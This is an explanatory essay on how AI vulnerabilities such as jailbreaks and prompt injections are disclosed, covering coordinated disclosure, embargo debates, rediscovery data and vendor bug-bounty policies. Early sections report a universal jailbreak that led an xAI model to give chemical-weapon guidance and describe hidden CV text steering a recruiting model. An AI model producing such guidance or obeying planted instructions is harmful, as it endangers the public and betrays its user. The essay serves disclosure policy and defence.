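# Disclosing vulnerabilities in AI systems: binary disclosure, bug bounties and the conflict of interest in vendor-run review

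## AI vulnerabilities and how software flaws are disclosed

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling others about a weakness in a product. Software researchers and companies have argued since the late 1980s over the customs for whom to tell, in how much detail, and when. These customs only partly fit the weaknesses of chatbots and other AI systems. The main parties are the vendor, the company that develops a model or product and can change it, and the finder, the person or organisation that discovers the weakness.

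In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, of the AI safety research programme MATS, had a way of prompting a model from xAI (now SpaceXAI) that got past its safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. The answers included step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Posting the method online would have alerted the public but also helped anyone who wanted the same answers. Telling only xAI would have left the company to decide what happened next, even though other companies' models might have had the same weakness and a government might have wanted to know. Barton-Cooper wrote to the address xAI gives for problems with its models, enclosed screenshots, and received only an automated reply. This account comes from one party to the exchange, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) give it as part of a case for reform in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*.

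### Terms

"Flaw" is the broadest term in the subject. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting form, defines it as any conditions or behaviours that let someone violate a written or unwritten policy on an AI system's safety, security or other undesirable effects. Suppose a school tells its AI homework helper to give hints and never whole answers. If the helper gives whole answers to every geography question, it has a flaw, even if no pupil has noticed. An incident is a real-world event that has led to harm, loss or a broken rule, such as a pupil copying a geography essay from the helper.

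"Vulnerability" is narrower, but definitions vary. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has handled reports of software flaws for decades. Its *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* uses nearly the same definition, except that the policy at stake must be a security policy. The CVE programme, which runs the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, requires damage to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A homework website that shows one pupil's saved chats to another has a vulnerability under both definitions. The geography answers break a teaching rule but expose nobody's data, so they hardly count under the CVE definition. The choice of word can therefore determine whether a vendor's reporting channel accepts a finding.

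A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, and a transferable one also works on other vendors' models. Jailbreaks range from trivial to very dangerous, and the AI company Anthropic has noted that the field lacks an agreed scale for rating their severity.

In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them against its user's interest. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One applicant puts invisible text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so. Unlike a jailbreak, which the user carries out, this attack makes the user the victim.

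### Flaws around the model and flaws in the model

An AI product consists of a trained model and ordinary software, such as the website, the account system and the code libraries that run the model. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell and Ghosh, 2024) separates reports about that software from reports about the model. Libraries such as NumPy, TensorFlow and PyTorch have had conventional vulnerabilities, which are given CVE entries and handled through the usual disclosure procedure. Flaws in a model's learned behaviour are different because they don't come from a line of code that a programmer wrote. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that models are shaped by data, so their vulnerabilities are often hard to identify precisely but can still be easy to exploit.

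Ordinary errors also differ from vulnerabilities. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some spam, so the vendor learns very little from a report of one missed email. Cattell and Ghosh value a report that describes a repeatable way to bypass the filter.

The CVE catalogue has not treated borderline cases consistently. Proofpoint, an email security company, ran a model that returned its exact output to outsiders, which made the model easy to copy. That flaw received a CVE number, and Proofpoint fixed it by returning less information. When researchers found a way to bypass Cylance's malware detector, CERT/CC published a note about it, but the flaw received no CVE number.

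Some security specialists think the distinction matters less than the result. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) calls this view outcome-oriented. Under it, a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it works on a database or a language model. That seems right for leaks, but it does not help much with Barton-Cooper's finding, where the harm lay in what the model would explain, and no data leaked and no service went down.

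### The steps of coordinated disclosure

Coordinated disclosure means telling the vendor about a flaw privately, then publishing it after a fix or an agreed deadline. CERT/CC describes it as a process in which the participants keep asking what they should do and "who else needs to know what, and when", until there is nothing left to do and nobody else needs to know. For a software flaw, the process usually runs as follows.

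1. Report. The finder writes to the vendor with enough detail for someone else to repeat the attack. NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* recommends a dedicated email address or web form, so that the message reaches people who can act on it.
2. Acknowledgement. The vendor confirms that it has the report and is looking at it. If nobody answers, the finder can go to a coordinator, a third party that receives reports, informs the affected vendors and manages publication. Barton-Cooper's report to xAI got no further than this step.
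3. Reproduction. The vendor's engineers try to make the flaw appear. CERT/CC warns that some reports leave out what the engineers need, and that others describe a problem the vendor already knows about.
4. Severity. Few development teams can work on every valid report at once, so they rank them. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns the judgement into a number.
5. Fix. The vendor writes and tests a patch, or failing that a workaround, and the finder may check that it works.
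6. CVE identifier. The flaw gets its own number in the CVE catalogue, which dates from 1999, so that everyone who discusses it knows they mean the same thing. Bodies called numbering authorities issue the numbers within their own fields. The organisation MITRE stands above them and settles disputes.
7. Publication. The vendor, the finder or the coordinator publishes an advisory, often with credit to the finder. Whoever runs the software then has to install the patch.

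### Embargoes, deadlines and contracts

The people who know about a reported flaw agree not to publish it until the advisory is released. This embargo gives the vendor time to fix the flaw, but CERT/CC has found that leaks become more likely as more parties join and as the embargo lengthens. In 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim negotiated a five-day embargo with Linux distributors over a flaw called Dirty Frag. Third parties who had found the same flaw on their own broke the embargo within hours, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*.

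People have long disagreed about who should control the length of an embargo. CERT/CC, a federally funded American centre, was founded in 1988. *CERT's Current Process*, an entry in the handbook Gray Hat Hacking, describes this as a reaction to the first major virus outbreak on the internet. In those years only a small circle of people shared knowledge of weaknesses, and some used it to defend systems while others used it to attack them. Bugtraq, an open mailing list, later gave administrators and would-be attackers the same material. According to a 2003 paper from the SANS Institute, a security training body, anyone could now read how to break into a system and download the tools.

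In October 2000, CERT/CC announced in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000) that it would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for cases such as active attacks or flaws in a shared standard. It answered the objection that unfixed flaws were better kept quiet by saying that people routinely published them before vendors had had a fair chance to respond, often with working attack code. The policy was nevertheless controversial. Most commercial researchers adopted a compromise called "responsible disclosure", which SC Media's *The politics of vulnerabilities* summarises as publishing full information about a flaw while holding back programs that exploit it.

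The 90-day convention owes most to Project Zero, a team Google set up in 2014 to look for unknown flaws in any vendor's software. For more than a decade before that, its researchers had let vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months and some never came (Project Zero, 2019). (The team calls that older practice "coordinated vulnerability disclosure", a narrower use of the phrase than the one above.) Project Zero then gave vendors 90 days. Of 2,131 flaws under that deadline by July 2025, only 95 became public without a patch. Vendors can therefore meet a fixed date when a well-known Google team sets it. An unknown finder might do worse, since some vendors, as Project Zero acknowledges, put its reports ahead of others that carried no deadline.

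Some object that publishing an unfixed flaw endangers users. Project Zero responds that such cases are rare and that its reports usually describe only one step in a longer attack, so an attacker still has a lot of work to do. This is a good answer for most software bugs, but not for a universal jailbreak, which may work on its own.

AI has led Project Zero and Anthropic to shorten their 90-day disclosure deadlines. Since 2021, Project Zero had waited a further 30 days after a timely fix before publishing details, so that users could install the fix. It dropped the extra 30 days on 13 November 2026, and its deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, justifies the changes on the grounds that language models help attackers find the same bugs sooner and work out an attack from a patch almost at once. On 16 November,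 Anthropic published *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Instead of 90 days, it will allow 30 days for high- or critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others when it reports flaws in other people's software from January 2027.

The two policies treat severity differently. Project Zero ignores it when setting deadlines, because attackers are no less likely to find a minor bug than a serious one. Both policies set a much shorter deadline of seven days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

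Shorter deadlines strain the people who write the fixes. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026), a maintainer who already worked to a 90-day maximum, described processes "bursting at the seams" under the volume of reports. Vendors told Project Zero that suddenly cutting the deadline could expose users to unfixed flaws, pull engineers away from worse bugs that had no deadline, and lead some companies to stop trying. Project Zero's gradual timetable is a concession to these vendors.

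A vendor can also publish standing terms for people who find flaws. A disclosure programme gives them a reporting channel and rules but no payment; the NCSC runs one for its own websites. A bug bounty also pays for accepted findings, and Piao and colleagues cite earlier research showing that bounties increase the number of reports. Either may include a safe harbour, which is a promise not to ban or sue people who test in good faith.

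Some bounties also require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids the finder to discuss the work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the older norm as an embargo of a few months, during which the finder could still warn other affected parties in private. An NDA with no end date lets the vendor block disclosure permanently, even after it has fixed the flaw.

### Where AI behaviour departs from the procedure

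The first difficulty is reproducing the flaw. A software bug generally appears whenever the conditions for it hold, but a model may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. Cattell and Ghosh observe that such flaws often have no clear line between an exploited and an unexploited state. If a jailbreak works on one attempt in fifty, an engineer who tries it twenty times has about a two in three chance of seeing it fail every time, and would need roughly 150 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it work at least once. An attacker can keep trying. For this reason Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, want reports on a model's outputs to include how often the bad output appears.

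The fix is harder to define too. For a flaw in learned behaviour, the vendor may have to retrain the model, change its design or narrow its purpose, or it may put a filter in front of the model. None of these removes the fault the way correcting a line of code does. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by making the database treat the text only as data. A language model has no such separation, because it works on a single stream of text and predicts what comes next, and David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. A filter that blocks known phrases does little, because an attacker can keep rewording the instruction.

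How far this sets AI apart from other software is debatable. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) accepts that many of the best-known AI vulnerabilities have no known fix, but adds that conventional security also has unpatchable flaws and manages them by making attacks harder to carry out. Google has said that it keeps jailbreaks out of its disclosure programmes partly because fixing them takes long-term effort. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, and say that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. They and Google may both be right, because a vendor can often stop a particular jailbreak quickly and still be unable to rule out the next one. It therefore makes sense for an embargo to last until the particular jailbreak stops working, but not until the general weakness disappears, which might never happen.

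Longpre and Appel report that a weakness in one general-purpose AI system is often present in similar ones, and that recipients of reports do not pass them on by default, so the finder has to write to each company separately. Software products that share a component can also share its flaws, but the component's maintainer can usually write one patch for all of them. Separately trained models have no common maintainer, so each vendor must find its own fix at its own pace. If the finder publishes once the first vendor is ready, the other vendors' models remain exposed. The NCSC and Britain's AI Security Institute listed how to handle attacks that transfer between models among the open questions when they backed public reporting of safeguard bypasses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

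Fixes are easier to deploy for hosted models, which run on the vendor's computers and reach users over the internet, because the vendor can change the model for everyone at once. Nobody has to install anything, and attackers get no patch to analyze. But users generally cannot tell which version they are using, and Cattell and Ghosh point out that the problem can no longer be reproduced after the change. Outsiders then cannot check what the flaw was or how serious it was. CVE numbers for hosted services are rare, and the finder's saved records may be the only evidence outside the company.

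Some vendors publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, for anyone to download and run. If a flaw is found later, the vendor can issue a corrected version, but it cannot recall or alter the copies people already have, and a filter on its own servers has no effect on a model running on someone else's. Old, unpatched copies of ordinary software also stay in use, but most of their users have some reason to update because it would make them safer, whereas someone who wants a model's forbidden answers has a strong reason to keep the old version.

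## Binary disclosure, or the choice between publishing and withholding

Binary disclosure means treating disclosure as a choice between publishing a finding and keeping it secret. The habit is common, though security researchers have no settled name for it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, people who find a dangerous jailbreak in a model from OpenAI or Anthropic can enter a bounty programme whose contract may silence them permanently, or post the method on X, as many do.

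Choosing to publish or withhold decides four things at once: who learns of the flaw, how much they learn, when they learn it, and whether news that the flaw exists has to come with the method. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper could in principle have given xAI the whole method, told a government the same day that the model would explain how to build a chemical weapon, and told the public a month later that a universal jailbreak had existed. Only xAI would have needed the prompt. A binary choice about publication excludes this plan. The plan is a form of tiered disclosure, which has a longer history in biosecurity.

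The usual practices differ on these points as follows.

| Practice | Who learns of the flaw | How much | When | Existence separate from method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | Everyone | Everything, often with a working attack | At once | No |
| Coordinated disclosure | The vendor, then everyone | The vendor gets everything, the public often somewhat less | The public waits for a fix or a deadline | Partly, if the advisory leaves out the attack |
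| Private reporting | The vendor | Everything | At once, with no date for the public | No, the public gets neither |
| Permanent secrecy | Nobody beyond the finder | Nothing | Never | No, the public gets neither |

Coordinated disclosure is already not binary in its timing, but none of the four practices gives the public early news of a flaw while keeping the method private. Two researchers, Dave Maynor and Jon Ellch, tried roughly that at the Black Hat security conference in 2006. They said they could take over an Apple laptop in under a minute, and they showed a video of the attack instead of releasing the details. In *Faux Disclosure*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2006) recommended an essay that gave the practice that name. He thought a retreat from full disclosure would give vendors less reason to fix flaws.

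### The case for publishing

Schneier set out the argument at more length in a 2007 essay that called full disclosure a "damned good idea". He argued that people who favour secrecy make two false assumptions: that attackers cannot find flaws for themselves, and that companies will spend money fixing flaws nobody else has heard of. Attackers had proved good at finding secret flaws. A flaw mostly harms users, so it costs the vendor little until it brings bad publicity. Economists call a cost that falls on somebody else an externality, and publication brings part of that cost back to the vendor.

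He supported this with a short history. At first, researchers privately sent details of flaws to software companies, which ignored them and sometimes threatened to sue. Researchers then announced that flaws existed without giving details, and the companies called the flaws "theoretical". The companies started issuing patches routinely only after researchers published the full details.

The history is one participant's recollection, but some measurement supports it. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) describes a study in which Ashish Arora and four colleagues compared immediate publication with giving the vendor notice first. They found that vendors patched faster after immediate publication and were more likely to patch at all. Attacks on the published flaws also increased, possibly from zero, so the overall effect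 on the public could still have been negative.

Even if pressure works, it may not require publication. A contributor to the security blog Shostack + Friends replied to Schneier in 2006 that vendors act because of the threat of full disclosure and its effect on customers. Schneier nearly agrees in a later essay, where he accepts that giving the vendor a head start is a good idea, so long as full disclosure remains the threat behind it. His argument from pressure therefore supports a finder's right to publish eventually, and is a strong objection to contracts that remove that right, but it gives no reason to publish on the first day.

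Two other arguments for disclosure do not depend on the vendor's motives. The first is that users need to know about flaws to judge their own risk when choosing a product or deciding whether to switch off a feature. This assumes that they can act on the warning. The second is that disclosure helps the security community learn. In a 2004 exchange with Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, Ariel Waissbein argued that the benefit comes when the community studies its mistakes, builds a theory around them and finds general solutions. That requires publishing the method, or at least enough of it to study, but rarely requires publishing it immediately.

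### The case for withholding

Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the publication of vulnerability details "information anarchy". He wanted researchers to keep the details to themselves and stop arming attackers (Schneier, 2001, *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*). In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla developed this complaint into a model and went further than Culp. He argued that finding and disclosing routine flaws was of doubtful benefit to the public, even when the vendor released a patch on the day of disclosure.

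The argument starts from slow patching. Months after an advisory, a large number of machines still lack the fix, and attackers who read the advisory can break into them. Disclosure with a patch therefore has a cost, which Rescorla calls C_pub. If the finder tells nobody, one possibility is that no attacker ever finds the flaw, and the cost is zero. The other is that an attacker does find it and exploits it in private for a while, at a cost of C_priv. Someone eventually notices, the vendor issues an advisory, and the public cost follows as well. If p is the probability that an attacker finds the flaw, disclosure lowers the expected cost only when

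p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the public phase causes losses of 100 and the private phase losses of 25. Disclosure then reduces expected losses only if p is above 80 per cent. Rescorla expected smaller losses in the private phase, since few attackers know about the vulnerability and widespread use would soon reveal it. The smaller those losses are, the closer p must be to 100 per cent for disclosure to be worthwhile.

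To estimate p, Rescorla asked whether software runs out of flaws. Two finders will often find the same flaw if they are steadily depleting a small supply, but rarely if the supply is huge. He measured the age at discovery of 1,391 vulnerabilities from a public database. He also tracked the quarterly rate of discovery in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, and found no significant fall in any of them. On the reading most favourable to disclosure, flaws had a half-life of about two and a half years, but the data were also consistent with a supply that never shrinks.

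Rescorla then accepted, for the sake of argument, his opponents' claim that attackers would eventually find every flaw. Even then, delay has value, because people would rather suffer a given loss later than now. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the future loss is worth 89 per cent of the same loss today, so discovery by an attacker would have to cause about 12 per cent more harm than disclosure by a researcher for disclosure to be the better choice. At a rate of 12 per cent, it would have to cause about 52 per cent more.

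Rescorla's conclusion is narrower than the paper's title suggests. He exempted research into new classes of flaw, which answers part of Waissbein's objection. He also noted that the calculation changes if a vendor can fix a flaw without disclosing it. He doubted that this would work for ordinary software, because of persistent rumours that attackers reverse-engineer patches to find the flaws being fixed.

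### How often two people find the same flaw

Schneier and Rescorla disagree mainly about rediscovery, or how likely others are to find the same flaw independently. Keeping a flaw secret protects nobody if attackers are about to find it anyway. Thor Lancelot Simon told Rescorla that long experience pointed to a strong correlation between the bugs one person finds and those others find, and Rescorla conceded that the question was open.

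Ozment used Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 to estimate how often people find the same flaw independently. The bulletins credited outside finders for 182 flaws, and in 14 cases (7.7 per cent) two or three people had reported the same flaw independently. Ozment confirmed this from the finders' public reports or by writing to them. The figure is probably too low, since a second report counted only if it arrived while Microsoft was still working on the patch.

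*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used a larger set of more than 2,600 flaws and counted a flaw as a duplicate only when two different parties had reported it. The duplicate rate was 12.7 per cent overall, 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser, 14 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for the Android phone system. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the duplicates came within a month of the first report. This clustering may be partly an artefact, because people stop reporting a flaw once a patch is out.

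Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND reached a very different figure in 2017 when they studied zero-days, flaws that the public does not yet know about. According to the security company Flashpoint, they found an average of 6.9 years between private discovery and public disclosure. The results may not conflict, because many people search popular browsers and report what they find, while a private holder of a zero-day has a strong reason to keep it secret.

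These duplicate counts do not measure Rescorla's p, because they cover people who report to vendors, usually over a few months, while p concerns attackers over the whole life of a flaw. A 12.7 per cent rate is well below the 80 per cent in the invented example, but too high to support Rescorla's assumption that p is close to zero. Ozment's data on the OpenBSD operating system also suggested that the pool of flaws was shrinking, and a later analysis with more data found a decline too, though a slower one.

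*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a game between software vendors, users and a hacker. In this model, disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can search for new flaws cheaply. If searching is expensive, an advisory reveals a flaw the hacker would not have paid to find.

### Flaws found with a language model

Language models make it easier to search for vulnerabilities. In 2005, Ozment listed the use of similar tools as an obvious cause of rediscovery. In April 2026, Stanley asked other open-source maintainers what to do now that so many finders use similar models. Stanley was tempted to presume that others could trivially find any flaw that someone had found with a language model, and to stop handling such flaws under embargo. One worry was volume, and another was that companies feed users' prompts back into training, so a model might later help a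 second user find the same flaw.

Jacob Bachmeyer agreed and went further, telling Stanley that maintainers should treat these flaws as already public because any model will give similar answers to people who ask similar questions. In May he pointed to a case in which several groups using language models had reported the same issue during its embargo. He wrote in Stanley's thread that one malicious user of the same tool would be enough for an attack, and that a maintainer cannot know who else has run it. Willy Tarreau was increasingly working on the same assumption and thought embargoes "now play against security". Renaud Allard replied in Stanley's thread that they always had. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle told Stanley that the maintainers of the Linux kernel and of three widely used DNS servers, which translate website names into network addresses, seemed to agree.

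Greg Dahlman's reply to Stanley was more cautious. Dahlman distinguished flaws that turn up when someone runs a small model on a desktop computer from those that cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars in computing to find. Dahlman also thought leakage through training data was too slow to matter much, since the longest embargo on the lists in question was 14 days. Without an embargo, maintainers still have to write the patch. They have to abandon other work for each public emergency, and Dahlman expected this to slow fixes down.

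A finder posting as ROI AI had reported a dozen issues to Stanley's project, the cloud software OpenStack, and had yet to hear that any was a duplicate. The project had made one serious report public, and ROI AI told Stanley and the others that it would not have reported the bug had it known this would happen. This is a drawback of the presumption, because a finder who dislikes the policy can stop reporting. The dozen reports are also evidence about rediscovery, though they come from one finder and concern one project. At the 12.7 per cent rediscovery rate in *Taking Stock*, twelve reports would contain no duplicate about one time in five. The chance would fall to about 3 per cent at double that rate, and to about 1 in 4,000 at a rate of 50 per cent. The reports are therefore strong evidence against the idea that *every* such flaw is trivial to find again, but weaker evidence against the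 idea that models have doubled the old rate.

Dahlman's point about cost seems the most useful in the exchange, and it fits the hacker game above. The presumption is reasonable for a flaw that a cheap, widely available model finds from an obvious prompt, but much less reasonable for one that took an unreleased model or a large budget to find, at least until cheaper models can find it too. In the thread Stanley began, Jeffrey Walton pointed out that models can also sort reports, spot duplicates and draft patches, provided the project has good tests. Faster patches would make short embargoes easier to keep.

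### Deadlines as a middle course

A deadline may work better than secrecy or immediate publication if secrecy lets vendors delay patches and publication helps attackers. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a body such as CERT/CC that gives the vendor a protected period and publishes the vulnerability when it ends. The length of that period affects how fast the vendor writes the patch and how good the patch is. Working quickly costs the vendor more, while users bear the losses from delay.

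Ozment describes an earlier version of the model, in which the chance that an attacker has found the flaw rises every day. With no protected period, attackers learn of the flaw before a patch can exist. If the period is unlimited, the vendor works at its own preferred pace and leaves users exposed for too long. The best deadline lies in between and is shorter than the vendor would choose, even when some users never install the patch. Ozment complained, however, that the model left out the trade-off between the harm of early disclosure and the risk of rediscovery, which Rescorla and his critics were arguing about.

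Hasan Cavusoglu, Huseyin Cavusoglu and Srinivasan Raghunathan built a similar model and found no single deadline that suits every flaw. In their model, the right deadline depends on how hard the patch is to write, how dangerous the flaw is and who uses the product. When a flaw affects several vendors, no policy can guarantee that all of them will release a patch.

### A worked comparison

Most of what these models have in common can be summarized as a simple rule that the best policy is the one with the least total expected misuse before the fix. Each policy's total is the expected misuse per day multiplied by the number of days until the fix. If the daily rate changes partway through, the total is the sum of the expected misuse in each period.

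The figures in this example are invented. A finder has a jailbreak for a hosted model, and a few people are already using something similar, causing one unit of misuse a day. If the finder reports it privately with no deadline, the vendor takes 60 days to fix it. If the finder publishes immediately, misuse rises to 15 units a day, but the embarrassed vendor fixes it in three days. If the finder reports it privately with a 20-day deadline, the vendor fixes it on the last day.

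| Policy | Hosted model | Open weights, over one year |
|---|---|---|
| Private report, no deadline | 60 × 1 = 60 | 365 × 1 = 365 |
| Immediate publication | 3 × 15 = 45 | 365 × 15 = 5,475 |
| Private report, 20-day deadline, then publication | 20 × 1 = 20 | 20 × 1 + 345 × 15 = 5,195 |

For the hosted model, someone who considers only the first two rows would be right to publish, because that gives a total of 45 instead of 60. The deadline, which the binary choice leaves out, cuts the total to 20.

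If the vendor misses the deadline and takes three more days after the finder publishes on day 20, the total is 20 + 45 = 65, the worst result for the hosted model. But immediate publication would do better on average only if the vendor missed more than 56 per cent of such deadlines. Vendors missed fewer than 5 per cent of the deadlines set by Google's Project Zero, although they had more time and were dealing with Google.

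The case for immediate publication depends heavily on the assumption that the fix takes three days. Publication beats an open-ended private report only if the fix arrives within four days. Public pressure may achieve that if the delay came from neglect. If the engineers really need 30 days, pressure will not speed up the fix, and publication causes 450 units of harm. A finder often cannot tell whether the delay comes from neglect or from the difficulty of the fix.

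The maintainers' argument about language models amounts to a claim about the rate of misuse before publication. Suppose so many people can find the flaw that misuse already runs at three units a day. The 20-day deadline then leads to 60 units of misuse, while immediate publication still leads to 45. The two are equal at 2.25 units a day. Below that rate, waiting out the embargo leads to less misuse. Above it, immediate publication does, because the embargo mostly protects people who already have the method.

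The order changes completely with open weights, because no fix reaches the copies people already hold. The example therefore counts a year of misuse (also an invented period). Publication multiplies the misuse for that whole year, and a deadline postpones the increase by only 20 days. Keeping the method private is the only policy in the table that keeps the total at 365. Telling the developer is still worthwhile, because it can fix the next version, and companies that run the model for their own customers can add filters.

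This result depends on publication multiplying misuse by 15. But anyone with a model's weights can also train it further until it stops refusing. If most would-be misusers would do that anyway, publishing the jailbreak adds little misuse, and the benefits of open study could outweigh that harm.

### Where AI flaws change the sum

Attackers often need more than a published description to exploit a vulnerability in ordinary software. Rescorla cites work by Browne and colleagues in which intrusions stayed fairly rare while attackers had only a description, and rose sharply once a ready-made tool was available. A jailbreak prompt is usually both the description and the tool, and anyone who can copy text can use it, so publishing one is likely to increase misuse more than publishing a software bug of similar severity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak openly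 before it is fixed, because people could use it to collect dangerous information in the meantime.

Disclosure after a fix is less risky for hosted models than for software that users must patch themselves. Rescorla's case against disclosure relied on users who patch slowly and attackers who study patches, and neither applies to a hosted model. If the finder waits for the fix, most of the harm he attributed to disclosure disappears, along with most of his argument for permanent silence.

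Transferable jailbreaks complicate this. Suppose, again with invented figures, that three vendors' hosted models share a weakness, which the vendors need 10, 20 and 60 days to fix. Each unfixed model has one unit of misuse a day before publication and 15 after. Waiting for the slowest vendor gives a total of 90 units. Publishing on day 20 gives 95 if the last vendor then fixes the weakness in three days, and 650 if it still takes the full 60 days. Publishing to punish one slow vendor therefore risks more harm to the people exposed to misuse of its model, and the Cavusoglu model offers no policy that removes this risk.

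The number of undiscovered jailbreaks matters as much as the number of undiscovered bugs did to Rescorla. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple techniques that were already public. This suggests that an attacker can find *some* jailbreak without much trouble, even if nobody else finds the one in a given report. Keeping a single jailbreak secret, or fixing it, then protects less than it seems to. Reports are much more useful where the vendor can block a whole class of jailbreaks at once. In the rule's terms, the fix has to stop the misuse, not just make attackers switch to another prompt.

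Warnings about some AI flaws help the people at risk more than warnings about others. Users who learn that an email assistant is open to prompt injection can stop giving it access to private messages, but there is no setting they can change to protect themselves from a chatbot that will explain chemical weapons. Warnings about jailbreaks are useful to governments, other vendors and businesses choosing a model, and only the other vendors need to know the method to act on them.

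The rule also treats all misuse equally. That is tolerable for a jailbreak that produces spam. But when the worst outcome is a mass-casualty weapon, one successful user could outweigh everything else in the sum, so even a small increase in the number of people with the method matters a great deal. The rule should then weight each day's misuse by its expected harm, which is far harder to estimate than a number of days.

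Announcing the flaw without the method may put some of the pressure of publication on the vendor with less harm. Suppose the announcement prompts more people to look for the jailbreak and doubles misuse from one unit a day to two, again an invented figure. Total misuse is still lower than with a silent report that takes 60 days to bring a fix, provided the announcement brings one before day 30. The companies in Schneier's history dismissed such announcements as theoretical, and an AI vendor could do the same. A finder can make that harder by having a trusted outsider repeat the attack, or by publishing a proof that doesn't reveal the method.

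## What AI vendors accept, whom they protect and what they make public

A finder can report a vulnerability to the vendor first only if the vendor has a channel for receiving it. Piao and colleagues looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies drawn from lists of AI products kept by Gartner, a market research firm. They searched company websites, bounty platforms such as HackerOne, and web search results. For 96 companies, or 36 per cent, they found no reporting channel, not even an email address. Another 40 per cent ran a bug bounty, 16 per cent took reports under published rules without paying for them, and the remaining 21 companies offered little more than a contact address. Companies that build models were the least likely to lack a channel, at 8 per cent, compared with 68 per cent of those selling data science platforms.

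A vendor with a reporting channel may still not want reports about AI behaviour. Only 48 of the companies (18 per cent) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Piao and colleagues split the relevant text into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two of the researchers first sorted the same 100 passages independently and agreed closely (0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). The team then counted how often the policies accepted or excluded each kind of flaw.

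| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (confidently stated falsehoods) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages rest on small numbers. Three vendors expressly accept jailbreaks, which is 27 per cent of the 11 that mention them but about 1 per cent of the whole sample. Piao and colleagues also report 42 per cent for harmful output and 17 per cent for hallucination, but one or two policies could account for the differences. The order of the categories is more informative than the exact percentages. Vendors readily accept flaws described by the security rule they break, but are much less willing to accept those described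 by what the model writes.

The study sorts the companies into three profiles. Forty-six are proactive, meaning that their policies cover AI flaws and provide a way to report them. Only nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, ask for such reports and explain how they judge them. Twenty-nine, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, add AI products or types of flaw to an existing list with little explanation. The other eight, which included OpenAI at the time, paid nothing for AI issues but offered a separate form or mailbox. Another 115 companies are silent, meaning that their policies do not mention AI flaws. The remaining 103 are labeled restrictive, which is misleading because 96 of them have no reporting channel and only seven refuse AI reports outright. One of the seven, the bank Nubank, described its refusal as temporary.

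Piao and colleagues then compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that depends heavily on news reports. Discrimination, toxic output and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the incidents, but just 5 per cent of the vendors accept reports about these problems. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, like academic security researchers, pay a lot of attention to model theft and to inputs doctored to make a model err. Each of these two types of attack accounted for less than 10 per cent of the incidents. This is weak evidence that vendors guard against the wrong dangers. Reporters are probably more likely to notice a chatbot's insults than a stolen model, because the victim of the theft may never find out or may fix the problem quietly. The researchers also took the academic papers they studied from four security conferences, where technical attacks are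 bound to dominate.

Vendors were also slow to adopt these policies. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but Google and Microsoft were the first vendors to explicitly accept reports of such attacks, in 2023. The earliest AI clause in the sample, which Tripadvisor added in December 2018, excluded the company's AI product. Vendors began accepting reports of prompt injection sooner, and the work software company Asana was already doing so in 2020. Some vendors may have accepted AI reports earlier under general wording, which a search for AI terms would miss.

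### Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability

In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google's Brown and Jaycox (2024) give an unusually full explanation of why the company's AI bug bounty excludes jailbreaks. First, a jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person using it, so its effect on users is hard to assess. Second, Google rewards the first person to report a bug, but it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are duplicates. Third, a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, and fully mitigating them may be infeasible.

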